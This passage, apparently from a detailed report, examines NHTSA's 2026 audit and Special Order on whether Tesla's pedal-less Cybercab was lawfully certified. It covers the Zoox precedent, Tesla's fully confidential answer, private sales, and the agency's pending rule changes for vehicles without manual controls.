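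Tesla is at a disadvantage on fleet size. Zoox had not yet put the certified vehicle on public roads when it answered the Special Order. It stressed that it would keep every vehicle under its own control and could fix any problem quickly. When it received the commercial exemption, it had 105 vehicles, about 4% of one year's allowance. Tesla can still make the same argument about control because it owns its taxis, but it won't be able to once it sells Cybercabs to private buyers.

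Fares may matter even more. NHTSA let Zoox carry passengers throughout a 29-month investigation, so the agency does not necessarily stop a service while it examines the certification. But it allowed Zoox to earn money from rides only after making a formal finding about safety. According to InsideEVs, Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August 2026, four years after it announced its certification.

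### What the precedent is worth

The Zoox case makes NHTSA's reading of the standards clearer than its 2016 letter to Google did. The agency repeated in the Special Order what it had said about the brake pedal in 2020. It had told Google only that it lacked a way to judge whether the view from the mirrors could go to software instead of a driver. With Zoox, its inspectors recorded the missing mirrors as an apparent noncompliance, even though the vehicle had cameras and other sensors covering its surroundings. Tesla's argument that cameras can replace mirrors is therefore weaker than the 2016 letter alone would suggest.

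Parts of Zoox's case help Tesla. Zoox's exemption does not cover FMVSS 101 on controls and displays, FMVSS 114 on rollaway or FMVSS 126 on stability control. Its vehicle has no driver controls either, so it must meet those standards some other way or fall outside the parts that assume a human driver. NHTSA was willing to let the vehicle into commercial service without exempting it from those standards, which suggests that the agency accepts this in practice. The inference is tentative because an exemption is not a ruling on the standards it leaves out.

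NHTSA never issued a final decision that Zoox had broken the law, and no court considered the question. The agency's inspectors recorded "apparent" noncompliances, Zoox disputed them, and the agency closed the audit without resolving the dispute. The commercial exemption did not require NHTSA to rule on Zoox's original argument that the vehicle already complied, because Zoox stopped asking the agency to accept that argument when it applied for relief.

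Tesla can make the argument that Zoox set aside, or a different one. It may have facts that Zoox lacked, such as tests with temporary controls. NHTSA could also change its interpretation, but it would have to explain why a missing brake pedal violated FMVSS 135 in Zoox's vehicle but not in Tesla's. Zoox would have reason to object, because it accepted a limit on its fleet, a ban on sales and federal control over where it operates in order to run a car without a brake pedal.

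## What did NHTSA order Tesla to explain by 30 September?

A week after opening its investigation, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a binding demand for sworn answers. The order, dated 10 September 2026, contains 21 requests. The agency asked how Tesla had tested and certified the Cybercab, which requirements Tesla had decided did not apply, and whether it had relied on controls that the cars do not have in service. The original deadline was 30 September, but NHTSA later extended it to 30 October.

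### The investigation behind the order

In the one-page record opening audit query AQ26002, NHTSA wrote that it would examine the basis of Tesla's certification "and related issues", which allows the audit to expand. The Zoox audit began with almost the same wording, and its inspectors also found the wrong windshield glass.

No crash led to the audit. The record lists its origin as "Public Information", and the car's lack of pedals was publicly visible. NHTSA is separately investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 3.2 million vehicles after crashes in poor visibility, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch*. The Cybercab runs very similar software, but AQ26002 concerns the certificate.

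Press accounts differ on which NHTSA office is responsible. Electrek named the Office of Defects Investigation, which looks for dangerous faults, while WardsAuto named the Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance (OVSC), which checks cars against the standards. Both offices appear on the record, but its title is "OVSC Resume" and its subject is compliance.

The estimate of 1,000 vehicles is about 22 times the number of Cybercabs then registered in Texas. The state's records listed 420 autonomous Teslas, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to the journalist David Shepardson. NHTSA may have been counting cars that Tesla had built and labelled but not yet registered. Including them would make sense in an audit of the certification, since Tesla makes the same declaration for every labelled car.

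Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said in the NHTSA announcement that the agency supports automated vehicles but needs to ensure that "all of our laws are followed".

In Zoox's case, NHTSA issued the Special Order first and later explained that it had opened the audit based on the company's answers and other information. The stated focus also differed slightly, as NHTSA singled out test procedures that Zoox had developed itself. The record opening the Cybercab investigation does not mention such procedures, though the Special Order to Tesla also covers testing.

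### The power to demand answers

NHTSA did not need a Special Order to obtain Tesla's test records, because section 30166 of the Safety Act lets it demand information from manufacturers, and it often does so by ordinary letter. In one defect investigation, NHTSA cited the section and asked Tesla for numbered responses to help its staff evaluate the alleged defect. In a similar request for an earlier audit query, NHTSA defined "document" broadly enough to cover hard drives, floppy disks and backup tapes.

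NHTSA's chief counsel signs a Special Order, which is issued under section 30166(g)(1)(A) and requires answers under oath. Tesla had received one before, when NHTSA (2021) asked whether the company's non-disclosure agreements discouraged people trying out Full Self-Driving from reporting safety problems. That order contained four requests and the Cybercab order contained 21, but both gave Tesla 20 days to respond.

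The 2021 order shows how much work an answer can involve. A responsible officer had to declare that Tesla had searched its documents diligently and that its answers were complete and correct. Where NHTSA wanted a detailed explanation, Tesla could not simply refer to documents. It had to list any document it withheld as legally privileged and explain why. It also had to report any relevant documents it had lost or destroyed, and correct its answers if it later learned something new.

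The Cybercab order likewise requires a sworn statement from a responsible officer that the answers are complete and accurate, according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, signed the order and addressed it to Tesla's head of litigation and its associate general counsel for regulatory affairs.

An audit query is the investigation itself, in which NHTSA can make demands by ordinary letter or by Special Order. Both rely on section 30166, so Tesla could not safely ignore even an ordinary letter. Lambert instead called the audit query a request and the Special Order a legal demand.

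If Tesla did not answer fully, NHTSA could ask the Justice Department to sue. Tesla could also face civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations, as Scott (2026), in *NHTSA Presses Tesla*, reported. Many reports gave only the larger figure, but at the daily rate a single continuing violation would take a long time to reach it:

$139,000,000 ÷ $27,874 ≈ 4,987 days, or nearly 14 years.

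If a court counted each of the 21 requests as a separate violation, Tesla would reach the maximum penalty after about eight months of answering none of them. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost Tesla at most $836,220. Any penalty for putting noncompliant cars on the road would be separate.

The oath probably puts more pressure on Tesla than the daily fine. An officer must take personal responsibility for the answers, and NHTSA can check them against the cars and Tesla's records. The 2021 order warned that falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison. But the criminal provision it cited, section 30170, covers people who mislead the agency about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone, so it does not fit a dispute over certification well.

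### The fleet, the tests and the evidence against compliance

NHTSA asked for the size of the Cybercab fleet, the cities where it operates, and the limits on its speed and the roads it can use. A satisfactory answer would give separate figures for the cars Tesla has built, those it has certified and those that carry paying passengers, with dates and places for each. These figures would clarify what the estimate of 1,000 refers to, whether any cars have left Texas, and whether Tesla is still treating some Cybercabs as test vehicles, which the Safety Act allows on public roads without certification.

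The Cybercab's speed limit could affect the brake evidence. FMVSS 135 has a formula for cars that cannot reach the usual test speed of 100 km/h. If Tesla used the formula because software keeps the Cybercab below that speed, it would have to show that the limit is a fixed property of the car, because an operating rule that Tesla can change with an update would be a weak basis for an easier test.

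The agency also wanted Tesla's supporting evidence and an explanation of how Tesla decided which standards apply. For each standard, a good answer would name the test or analysis, the laboratory, the date and the result. It would also identify the car Tesla tested and explain how that car differed from those in service. Zoox's 2022 answer is a useful model because Zoox counted how many standards it had assessed by NHTSA's own procedures and how many by modified or new ones.

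NHTSA is using these requests to check whether Tesla took reasonable care, which matters most where Tesla could not follow the official procedure. For stability control, Tesla would need to show that its software can reproduce the official steering pattern and that the car then stops rotating within the permitted time, not just state that the Cybercab handles safely.

Request 9 requires Tesla to hand over information indicating that the cars do not comply with an applicable standard, even if Tesla considered the test or analysis invalid. For example, if a car failed a test and Tesla's engineers decided that a sensor was faulty, Tesla would still have to disclose the result. It could argue that the test was invalid, and a convincing argument would include evidence of the fault and a valid repeat test.

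The request is directly relevant to the Safety Act's ban on false certificates, which NHTSA quoted in the order. An early warning from an engineer that the car needed a brake pedal could matter even if Tesla's lawyers later disagreed. If the warning was part of a request for legal advice, Tesla might claim privilege over it.

### Requirements that Tesla set aside

In request 10, NHTSA asked Tesla which requirements it had judged inapplicable and demanded a full justification for each decision. The request tests the argument that a rule about a control does not apply to a car without that control.

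Tesla would have to address FMVSS 135 clause by clause. If it said only that the standard does not apply to automated vehicles, it would also set aside the requirements for brakes on every wheel and a parking brake that holds on a slope.

For each clause, Tesla would then need to explain why the wording allows its reading. It would also have to address what NHTSA has already published. For example, an answer about the foot control would be incomplete without mentioning the agency's 2020 notice.

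The sworn answers also have to be consistent with each other. If Tesla treated the software as the driver for the warning lights but said the car has no driver for the headlamp switch, it would have to explain the difference. In 2016, NHTSA refused to let Google choose a different driver for different clauses.

The agency separately asked how the Cybercab complies without a formal exemption. Tesla has little room to rely on the coming rule changes in its answer, because planned changes do not suspend the current requirements. To answer satisfactorily, it would have to show that the car met the rules in force on the day Tesla certified it.

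### Brakes, mirrors and signals

NHTSA also asked about clauses that assume a human driver. Scott's account mentions those on warning lights, the gear display, turn signals, mirrors, the rearview camera, the stability control lights and the brake control. NHTSA has not said what evidence it would accept for each, so the middle column of the table is inferred from the standards and the agency's earlier statements.

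| Subject | What a satisfactory answer would have to contain | Argument it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Warning lights, including those for stability control | A list of the warnings, who or what receives each one, and proof that the car responds safely | The software is the driver |
| Gear display | A display that the occupants can see, or a reason why the clause does not cover the car | A rule that serves only a human driver does not apply |
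| Self-cancelling turn signals | The part that Tesla treats as the operating unit, what cancels the signal, and whether a person can cancel it by hand | The software is the driver, or the car has no such unit |
| Mirrors | Proof that the cars have the required mirrors, or a reading under which cameras can replace them | The software is the driver, or temporary equipment is enough |
| Rearview image | The area the image covers, how fast it appears, and who or what counts as the "vehicle operator" | The software is the driver |
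| Service brake control | A foot control in the cars that carry passengers, or a reading of the standard that does without one | All three of Tesla's possible arguments |

Request 19, on the brakes, is the hardest for Tesla to answer. NHTSA quoted the sentence in FMVSS 135 that requires a foot control and reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify that a car without one meets that provision. It then asked Tesla to explain in detail how the Cybercab complies.

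To answer that request, Tesla would have to identify a foot control or explain why NHTSA has misread its own rule. Short stopping distances would not answer it. Rivers allowed that the car might have a hidden control that nobody outside Tesla knows about. A hidden pedal would change the case, but Tesla's passenger guide says the car has no brake pedal.

Tesla has a stronger basis for answering the request about mirrors, because of what NHTSA told Google in 2016. But evidence that the cameras capture more than a mirror does would not by itself show that the car has the required equipment.

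### Temporary controls and driving by hand

Requests 5 to 7 concern controls that Tesla might attach to a Cybercab and later remove. NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the car with such controls, and whether Tesla relied on them or on other driver equipment for its certification. If it did, Tesla must name the standards involved and explain how removing the equipment complies with the ban on making safety equipment inoperative.

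The agency seems to have had this possibility in mind from the start. In its opening record, it wrote that the cars lack "permanently attached" controls, and it counted mirrors among those controls. Its question about other driver equipment could therefore cover temporary mirrors as well as a wheel and pedals.

A full answer would state which cars had the controls, when Tesla fitted and removed them, and what it used them for. The purpose matters most, because Tesla could much more easily defend a steering wheel used only for testing than a pedal fitted to satisfy the foot-control clause.

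If Tesla answered that it did not rely on temporary controls, the question about removing them would not apply. But Tesla could not then cite a pedal in its answer to request 19.

Reporters have found some evidence that a person can drive a Cybercab without attaching anything. A few days after the launch, Electrek (2026) described a manual control hidden in a touchscreen menu. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* called it a joystick for emergencies and suggested that a passenger would first have to call Tesla and justify using it.

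The joystick complicates the claim that nobody in a Cybercab can drive it. If a passenger could call up the joystick at will, Tesla would have to explain why the seat beside it still counts as a passenger seat under the 2022 crash-protection rule.

Tesla could reply that the rule's definition covers only traditional controls, and that a joystick is not immediately accessible if it appears only after Tesla's staff unlock it. Tesla would need to say who can unlock it, how fast the car can go once they do, and whether the software can overrule the person using the joystick.

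The joystick would not solve the brake problem, because a passenger operates it by hand. It could make the problem worse if it lets a person drive, since much of Tesla's case for leaving out the brake pedal depends on no human ever driving the car.

If Tesla reads request 5 narrowly, its reply might not mention the joystick. CarScoops described the request as about temporarily attached controls, and a menu on the screen is part of the car. Scott described the agency's interest more broadly, as including whether a human can operate the vehicle. An officer who has to swear that the answers are complete would be wise to disclose the joystick either way.

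### What observers made of it

Lambert wrote that NHTSA was asking Tesla to defend a certification the agency suspected was indefensible. The headline on Condon's earlier Associated Press report had also described regulators as "unconvinced" by Tesla's process. The order partly supports this reading. Its demand for contrary evidence and its quotation about false certificates suggest doubt, and NHTSA directly stated its view of the law on the foot control.

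Even so, NHTSA did not conclude in the order that the Cybercab is noncompliant. It asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls but did not claim that Tesla had, and it invited the company to give its justification for each requirement it had set aside. As of 23 October, the agency had announced no finding of a violation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

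This caution applies less to the brake pedal. If the agency keeps to its published view, it needs few new facts from Tesla about the pedal, though it would still have to make a formal decision before it could order a recall. But Tesla's answers about temporary controls and test methods could change the agency's assessment.

On 4 September, Lambert of Electrek predicted that the audit would probably be "another nothingburger", meaning that little would come of it. He based this mainly on the outcomes of previous NHTSA investigations of Tesla, and the agency had not yet sent its questions. Eleven days later, he called the Special Order an escalation.

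The escalation is easy to overstate, because after the Zoox case NHTSA seems to regard a Special Order as a normal way to examine the certification of a car without driver controls. Tesla's shares fell by about 1% on the day the order became widely known, too small a change to infer much about what investors expected.

The Zoox case ended without a recall or a penalty, which gives some support to the view that little will follow for Tesla. But Zoox had to accept an exemption and close federal supervision to get that result. The same terms would be a serious setback for Tesla, which plans to build Cybercabs in very large numbers.

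## What did Tesla answer, and what has happened since?

Tesla has answered the Special Order, but the public cannot read the answer because the company claimed confidentiality for all of it. Two weeks after the deadline, Tesla began taking orders for the Cybercab from private buyers.

### The extension and the one-sentence file

Tesla asked NHTSA to extend the original deadline by eight weeks, from 30 September to 25 November. According to Rivers, the agency extended it to 30 October. Tesla therefore had 50 days from the date of the order instead of 20. Neither Rivers nor EconoTimes gives Tesla's reasons for wanting more time.

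Tesla has often obtained extensions from NHTSA. In an investigation of traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla asked for five more weeks to answer one question, partly because about two weeks of its time had overlapped with major holidays (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA agreed to the date Tesla proposed. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla then got a second extension for crash data, including video, to 9 March, seven weeks after the original deadline. NHTSA was a little stricter over the Cybercab, allowing only about half the time Tesla wanted.

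Rivers reported on 6 November that Tesla had responded. The public version consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." It does not show which legal arguments Tesla made, whether the company relied on temporary controls, how it dealt with the missing brake pedal, or whether it answered all 21 requests in full.

The sentence states Tesla's claim, and Rivers does not mention any NHTSA ruling on whether that claim is justified.

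### How a company keeps its answers secret

Under NHTSA's rules on confidential business information (49 CFR Part 512), a company must mark the material it wants to protect, identify the legal ground for protecting it and explain why that ground applies. Someone at the company must certify, after making inquiries, that the company has not already released the information. The company must also supply a public copy with the confidential parts removed, which will be almost empty if it claims everything is confidential.

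NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, decides whether to accept the claim. From the time Tesla files until he decides, the agency must treat properly claimed material as confidential. Part 512 sets no fixed deadline for the decision unless someone requests the material under the Freedom of Information Act. If he rejects a claim, the company has time to seek reconsideration before NHTSA publishes anything.

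The usual ground for withholding is FOIA's exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. Courts used to ask whether disclosing information that a company had to submit would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Part 512 still contains the older test, which helps explain why companies tend to argue that their information meets both tests.

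Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows how the company argues for confidentiality. The letter comes from another audit query, in which NHTSA was examining whether Tesla had reported crashes on time. Tesla asked for secrecy "in perpetuity". It wrote that its answers revealed how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents, all of which competitors could use to improve their own products. It also argued that NHTSA had long treated such information as confidential, which amounted to an assurance of privacy.

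Tesla also made a weaker argument in that letter, that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. Courts applying the older test did not count bad publicity as competitive harm, even though it can cost a company money. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington also held, in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice*, that information is not "commercial" merely because disclosing it would have commercial consequences.

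Under section 30167 of the Safety Act, NHTSA may share confidential material with other officials who carry out the Act and disclose it when relevant to a proceeding under the Act. The agency may also publish it if the Secretary of Transportation decides that this is necessary for the Act's safety purpose. The section does not allow NHTSA to withhold information from a congressional committee entitled to it. The agency can therefore use everything Tesla sent when it decides whether the Cybercab complies, and can publish its own conclusions even if it keeps the test data secret.

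Anyone who wants to read Tesla's answer can file a FOIA request. NHTSA would then have to rule on Tesla's confidentiality claim and release any part that it can reasonably separate from the confidential material. Since 2016, agencies may withhold exempt material only if they foresee a harm that the exemption protects against, or if another law forbids disclosure. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court, where a judge considers the question afresh and NHTSA has to justify withholding the material. Tesla could also sue to stop a release. The process can easily take longer than the investigation.

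### Tesla's earlier claims

Tesla had claimed before that an entire answer was confidential. It did so in October 2021, in NHTSA's investigation of crashes between parked emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. It did so again in 2025, in the investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, which NHTSA had also used to question Tesla about its robotaxi plans. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla gave one response during meetings and claimed all of it as confidential, so no public version exists.

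At other times Tesla claimed confidentiality only for the parts it had marked, in nearly identical letters. A *Request for Confidential Treatment* from December 2025 concerns an investigation of Model Y door handles. Another from the same month covers data on 22 incidents that Tesla reported under NHTSA's standing order on crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. A third, from March 2026, covers eight more incidents. Electrek noted that Tesla also blacked out the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes.

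| Date | Subject | What Tesla claimed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles | The whole answer |
| Summer 2025 | Follow-up questions in the Full Self-Driving investigation | The whole answer |
| November 2025 | Timing of crash reports | Marked parts |
| December 2025 | Model Y door handles | Marked parts |
| December 2025 | Data on 22 reported incidents | Marked parts |
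| March 2026 | Data on eight reported incidents | Marked parts |
| October 2026 | Certification of the Cybercab | The whole file |

The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a company can mark nearly every page confidential. But Tesla has also asked for secrecy over door handles, so it is hard to infer from its Cybercab request that it is hiding a weak legal case.

NHTSA can publish its findings even when a company's answer is confidential, as it did in the Autopilot investigation. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, and when the agency closed the case in April 2024, it published an analysis of hundreds of crashes.

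### Should the answer be public?

Tesla has good reasons to protect some of what NHTSA asked for. The agency wanted test results and technical data on how the car brakes and steers without a driver, which could show a rival how Tesla solved problems the rival is still working on. Details of the hidden touchscreen control, or of how staff connect to a car remotely, might help someone tamper with a car. NHTSA can read all of this, so keeping it from the public does not stop the agency from checking the certificate.

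These reasons apply much less to Tesla's legal argument that FMVSS 135 does not require a pedal in the Cybercab, because that argument interprets a public rule that binds every carmaker. The argument probably has commercial value, as Tesla could say, because a competitor could copy it and avoid the cost of an exemption. But the competitor would gain only an understanding of what the law allows, and NHTSA would have to apply the same reading to everyone anyway.

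In its 2022 answer, Zoox left its legal argument public and hid most of the details. Nothing suggests that this harmed Zoox commercially, and it weakens any claim that companies answering such orders can expect NHTSA to keep their legal reasoning private.

Publishing Tesla's explanation would matter more for the Cybercab than for most cars, because passengers are already paying to ride in it and buyers are being asked to put down a deposit, yet neither group can examine the basis for its certification. Tesla certified the car itself and claimed the whole explanation as confidential, so its reasoning has been less open to outside criticism than that of Zoox, which applied for an exemption in a public docket.

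A redacted version containing the legal argument and a list of the standards Tesla considers inapplicable would address most of these concerns without revealing test data. Simshauser could require one by rejecting part of the claim.

### Orders from private buyers

On 21 October, nine days before the new deadline, Tesla told investors that it was trying to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, said all the cars coming off the line were going into the company's own robotaxi fleet. Tesla described the first deliveries as small. Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* calls them a pilot for studying how ownership and fleet management work once the cars leave Tesla's direct control.

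Musk said on the same call that Tesla would own the "vast majority" of Cybercabs and sell rides in them. Hogan noted that this differed from Musk's earlier pitch, in which private owners would pay for their cars by hiring them out as taxis.

Tesla opened orders on 13 November. Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, reported that buyers must pay a non-refundable deposit of $1,000 and subscribe to Tesla's driving software for $299 a month, with the first month included in the price. The order page offered the car for personal use and showed deliveries in Austin in December. If the subscription price never changed, the car and five years of software would cost

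$29,990 + (59 × $299) = $47,631,

before tax, insurance and electricity. The subscription is unusually important in this car. According to Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, the Cybercab needs it to operate, and an owner who stopped paying would have no steering wheel to fall back on.

The car will also drive only within areas that Tesla has mapped out for it, much as the taxi service does. 肖 described the terms of ownership as restrictive but did not list them, so it is unclear, for example, whether an owner may freely resell the car. Owners cannot yet earn money from it. Musk compared the planned network for hiring out private Cybercabs to a combination of Uber and Airbnb, but gave no starting date. When an investor asked whether Tesla would offer owners commercial insurance, he said the company was concentrating on expanding the service with as close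 to zero casualties as possible.

The Safety Act also bans offering a noncompliant car for sale. If the certificate is wrong, Tesla may have broken the law by opening orders, even before it delivered any cars. If NHTSA had granted the full eight weeks, Tesla would have opened orders 12 days before its answers were due.

Sales might finally let NHTSA buy a Cybercab to test, but Tesla currently chooses who may order one.

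### Cars that get stuck

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said Tesla would sell only "a few" Cybercabs that month because a car without a steering wheel or pedals can get stuck, and its owner has no simple way to move it. 肖 reported that when a car in the taxi fleet gets stuck, Tesla's staff drive it remotely. Musk said it would be dangerous to open this function to everyone on the internet, so Tesla was writing software to let owners free their own cars. Levin quoted him as saying the software should arrive "in like a week or two".

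According to Musk's description, people sometimes drive the Cybercab remotely. Remote controls do not count as driving controls under the 2022 crash-protection rule, so they do not turn a passenger seat into a driver's seat. But remote driving makes it harder to argue that a rule about how a driver brakes has no purpose in a Cybercab. Tesla could answer that a remote driver could not use a foot pedal inside the car.

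The owners' software could cause more difficulty. If it lets a person in the car steer with a phone or the touchscreen, NHTSA would have to consider whether that device counts as a manual driving control under the same rule. A button that makes the software try another way out would almost certainly not count, but an on-screen joystick that anyone could use at any time might. Musk did not say which kind Tesla was building.

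### New cities and a growing fleet

Tesla also extended the taxi service. On the October call, its director of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company aimed to start in Dallas in November, according to EconoTimes. By early December, Cybercabs were operating in the Austin and Dallas areas, and Tesla's robotaxi service as a whole covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. Most of those cities therefore had only Model Ys.

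Tesla plans to put Cybercabs into service in Miami on 10 December. A launch there would refute the argument that the cars never enter interstate commerce because Tesla builds and operates them entirely in Texas. That argument was already doubtful because Modern Robotics & A.I. published a photograph of a Cybercab on a California motorway on 19 September, though Tesla may have been running that car under the testing exception.

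Musk told shareholders that the service could not expand faster because Tesla first had to make sure the software could handle each area's most dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings. He did not cite the investigation as a reason.

The size of the fleet remains uncertain. Hogan wrote in October that Tesla had produced "a few hundred" Cybercabs for development. Six weeks later Tesla said there were more than 1,000 in Texas, the same figure NHTSA had estimated in September for all the cars under investigation. Tesla may have built several hundred cars in those six weeks, or the October figure may have left out cars already assigned to the taxi service. Tesla's total does not show how many cars were carrying passengers and how many were parked at the factory.

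On 3 December, Levin described the investigation as still under way. Reports of the shareholder meeting mention no NHTSA finding and no completed delivery to a private buyer. If Tesla finishes the owners' software on Musk's schedule, it could make the first deliveries in the second half of December, while NHTSA is still examining the confidential answers.

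## Are the standards about to change?

NHTSA is rewriting most of the rules that are obstacles to the Cybercab. In September 2026 it said it had begun eight rulemakings over the previous year, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and that it hoped to finish them "in the coming months". Until then, manufacturers must meet the existing standards. New rules would help Cybercabs built after they take effect, but probably not those already built.

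### The eight rulemakings

The Transportation Department included the eight rules in its regulatory agenda of 7 July 2026, a public list of the rules it is working on. They cover ten standards because NHTSA is revising two pairs together, according to *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. By late October, NHTSA had published proposals for five of the eight.

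| Standard | Planned change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 102: gear selection | Drop the gear display | Proposed 16 March 2026, comments closed 15 April |
| FMVSS 103 and 104: defrosting, wipers | Stop applying the requirements | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
| FMVSS 110: tire information | Allow more flexibility over the placard | Proposed 1 April 2026, comments closed 1 May |
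| FMVSS 135: brakes | Drop the hand and foot controls, keep the stopping distances | Proposed 26 June 2026, comments closed 26 August |
| FMVSS 108: lights and signals | Drop unnecessary manual controls | Proposed October 2026, comments closed 25 November |
| FMVSS 111: rear visibility | Set requirements for detecting objects behind the car | Planned |
| FMVSS 126: stability control | Adapt a standard that assumes a driver with a steering wheel | Planned |
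| FMVSS 201 and 208: crash protection | Revise the rules on sun visors and warning labels | Planned |

In its July announcement, NHTSA also said it intended to update FMVSS 101, on controls and displays, in what would be a ninth rulemaking. Together, the planned updates cover seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption. The eighth is FMVSS 205, on glass, which a driverless car can meet by using the right windshield.

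Some of the changes are minor. The tire proposal, described in National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026), mostly concerns a label. The lighting proposal matters more to Tesla because it would remove manual controls that a driverless car does not need, according to Garner-Bunch's *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (2026). That could settle the disputes over cancelling turn signals and switching headlamp beams. The proposal would also let manufacturers fit cyan lamps that show when software is driving, but Potter notes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that these would be optional. The public had until 25 November to comment, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

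The mirror rule is further behind, although Tesla needs it almost as much as the brake rule. The agenda entry that Sidley quotes refers to "functional requirements pertaining to detection of the test cylinders". These cylinders are the test objects for the backup camera, and the new rule would presumably require the car's software to detect them. NHTSA had no criteria for judging such software when it answered Google in 2016, and the rule would supply them. Until NHTSA finishes the mirror rule, Cybercabs would still lack the mirrors that FMVSS 111 requires, even if the brake rule changed.

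### A possible problem with the joystick

The published proposals on brakes, gears, windshields and tires help only vehicles without "manually operated driving controls", a term NHTSA defined in its 2022 crash-protection rule. The proposed change to FMVSS 102, for example, would make the gear display unnecessary in those vehicles. A vehicle with manual driving controls must still meet every existing requirement, even if software normally drives it.

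The Cybercab's hidden on-screen joystick could therefore keep Tesla from benefiting from the new rules. The definition covers controls within an occupant's reach "regardless of whether the occupant is actively using the system". In its March notice on FMVSS 102, NHTSA wrote that makers may equip some automated vehicles with manual controls "for specialized use". A joystick for freeing a stuck car could fit that description. As with the crash-protection rule, much would depend on who can unlock the joystick and on what Tesla's promised software lets private owners do.

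### The braking proposal

In June, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced that the agency would "eliminate the mandate" for brake pedals in vehicles that only software will ever drive. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, one reason is that a passenger who pressed a pedal by mistake could override the software. Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also gives the proposed definitions. The table compares the current rule with the proposed one.

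| Subject | Present rule | Proposed rule for cars without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Service brakes | A foot control activates them | On-board systems activate them |
| Parking brake | A hand or foot control | On-board systems activate it |
| "Service brake control" | In practice, the pedal | The component that turns an electronic command into braking input |
| Start of the stopping distance | When someone applies force to the control | When the system transmits the braking command |
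| Input during tests | Set limits on pedal force | An input that the manufacturer specifies |
| Brake warning light | In the driver's view | In view from every seat |
| Stopping distance from 100 km/h, cold brakes | 70 metres | 70 metres |

The requirement for on-board systems might still allow Tesla's staff to drive a stuck Cybercab remotely. In explaining the requirement, NHTSA rules out a system in which the braking signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle" (quoted in AAMVA, 2026). The Cybercab's own software can brake the car, so a remote link would be a second way to send that signal.

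For all vehicles, NHTSA would also stop requiring the parking brake to work by friction. A mechanical lock in the drivetrain would be enough if it passes the existing slope test and stays engaged without electricity.

A tester would send the car's brakes an electronic command and measure how far the car travels before stopping. Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, points out that engineers have not agreed on which signal corresponds to a person stamping on the pedal. The software may request a rate of deceleration in one car and a certain position for part of the brake system in another. NHTSA would let each manufacturer choose the signal and document it. An independent laboratory would then need the manufacturer's confidential signal codes to run the test.

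The fade test would be harder to adapt because it relies on limits on pedal force. Software that aims for a certain deceleration would automatically raise the brake pressure until the car reached it, so the car might pass with much less braking power in reserve. The car would still have to stop within 89 metres in one of the two hot stops from 100 km/h. But Shete notes that the proposal doesn't say whether testers should switch off the automatic compensation. Leaving it on would show them how the car behaves on the road, but they would have to switch it off to see the condition of the brakes.

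NHTSA also left open how a passenger should be able to stop the car. For now, it would treat dangerous designs as safety defects, so no standard would specifically cover the Cybercab's Stop button.

### What commenters objected to

NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of the law firm Varnum. On the last day, AAMVA, which represents state and provincial motor vehicle and law enforcement administrators in the US and Canada, urged the agency to put off the change. It argued that police and firefighters need manual brakes to control a vehicle in an emergency, especially one that has stopped working. It also wanted NHTSA to decide how a passenger's stop button and the automated brakes should work together before removing the pedal, and to require remote operators to hold driving credentials.

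State administrators have a particular reason to make this case now, because if NHTSA stops requiring a pedal, states probably could not require one themselves. Under the Safety Act, a state may not set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), the union federation that had opposed Zoox's exemption, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. It wanted enforceable rules for automated driving first, and it quoted the agency's 8 July letter to developers, which described driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. That evidence concerns how the software drives more than the brake controls. A pedal would help only if someone in the car pressed it in time. But the federation is right that the proposal would remove a manual backup before NHTSA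 has set any standard for the system that replaces the driver.

### From proposal to binding rule

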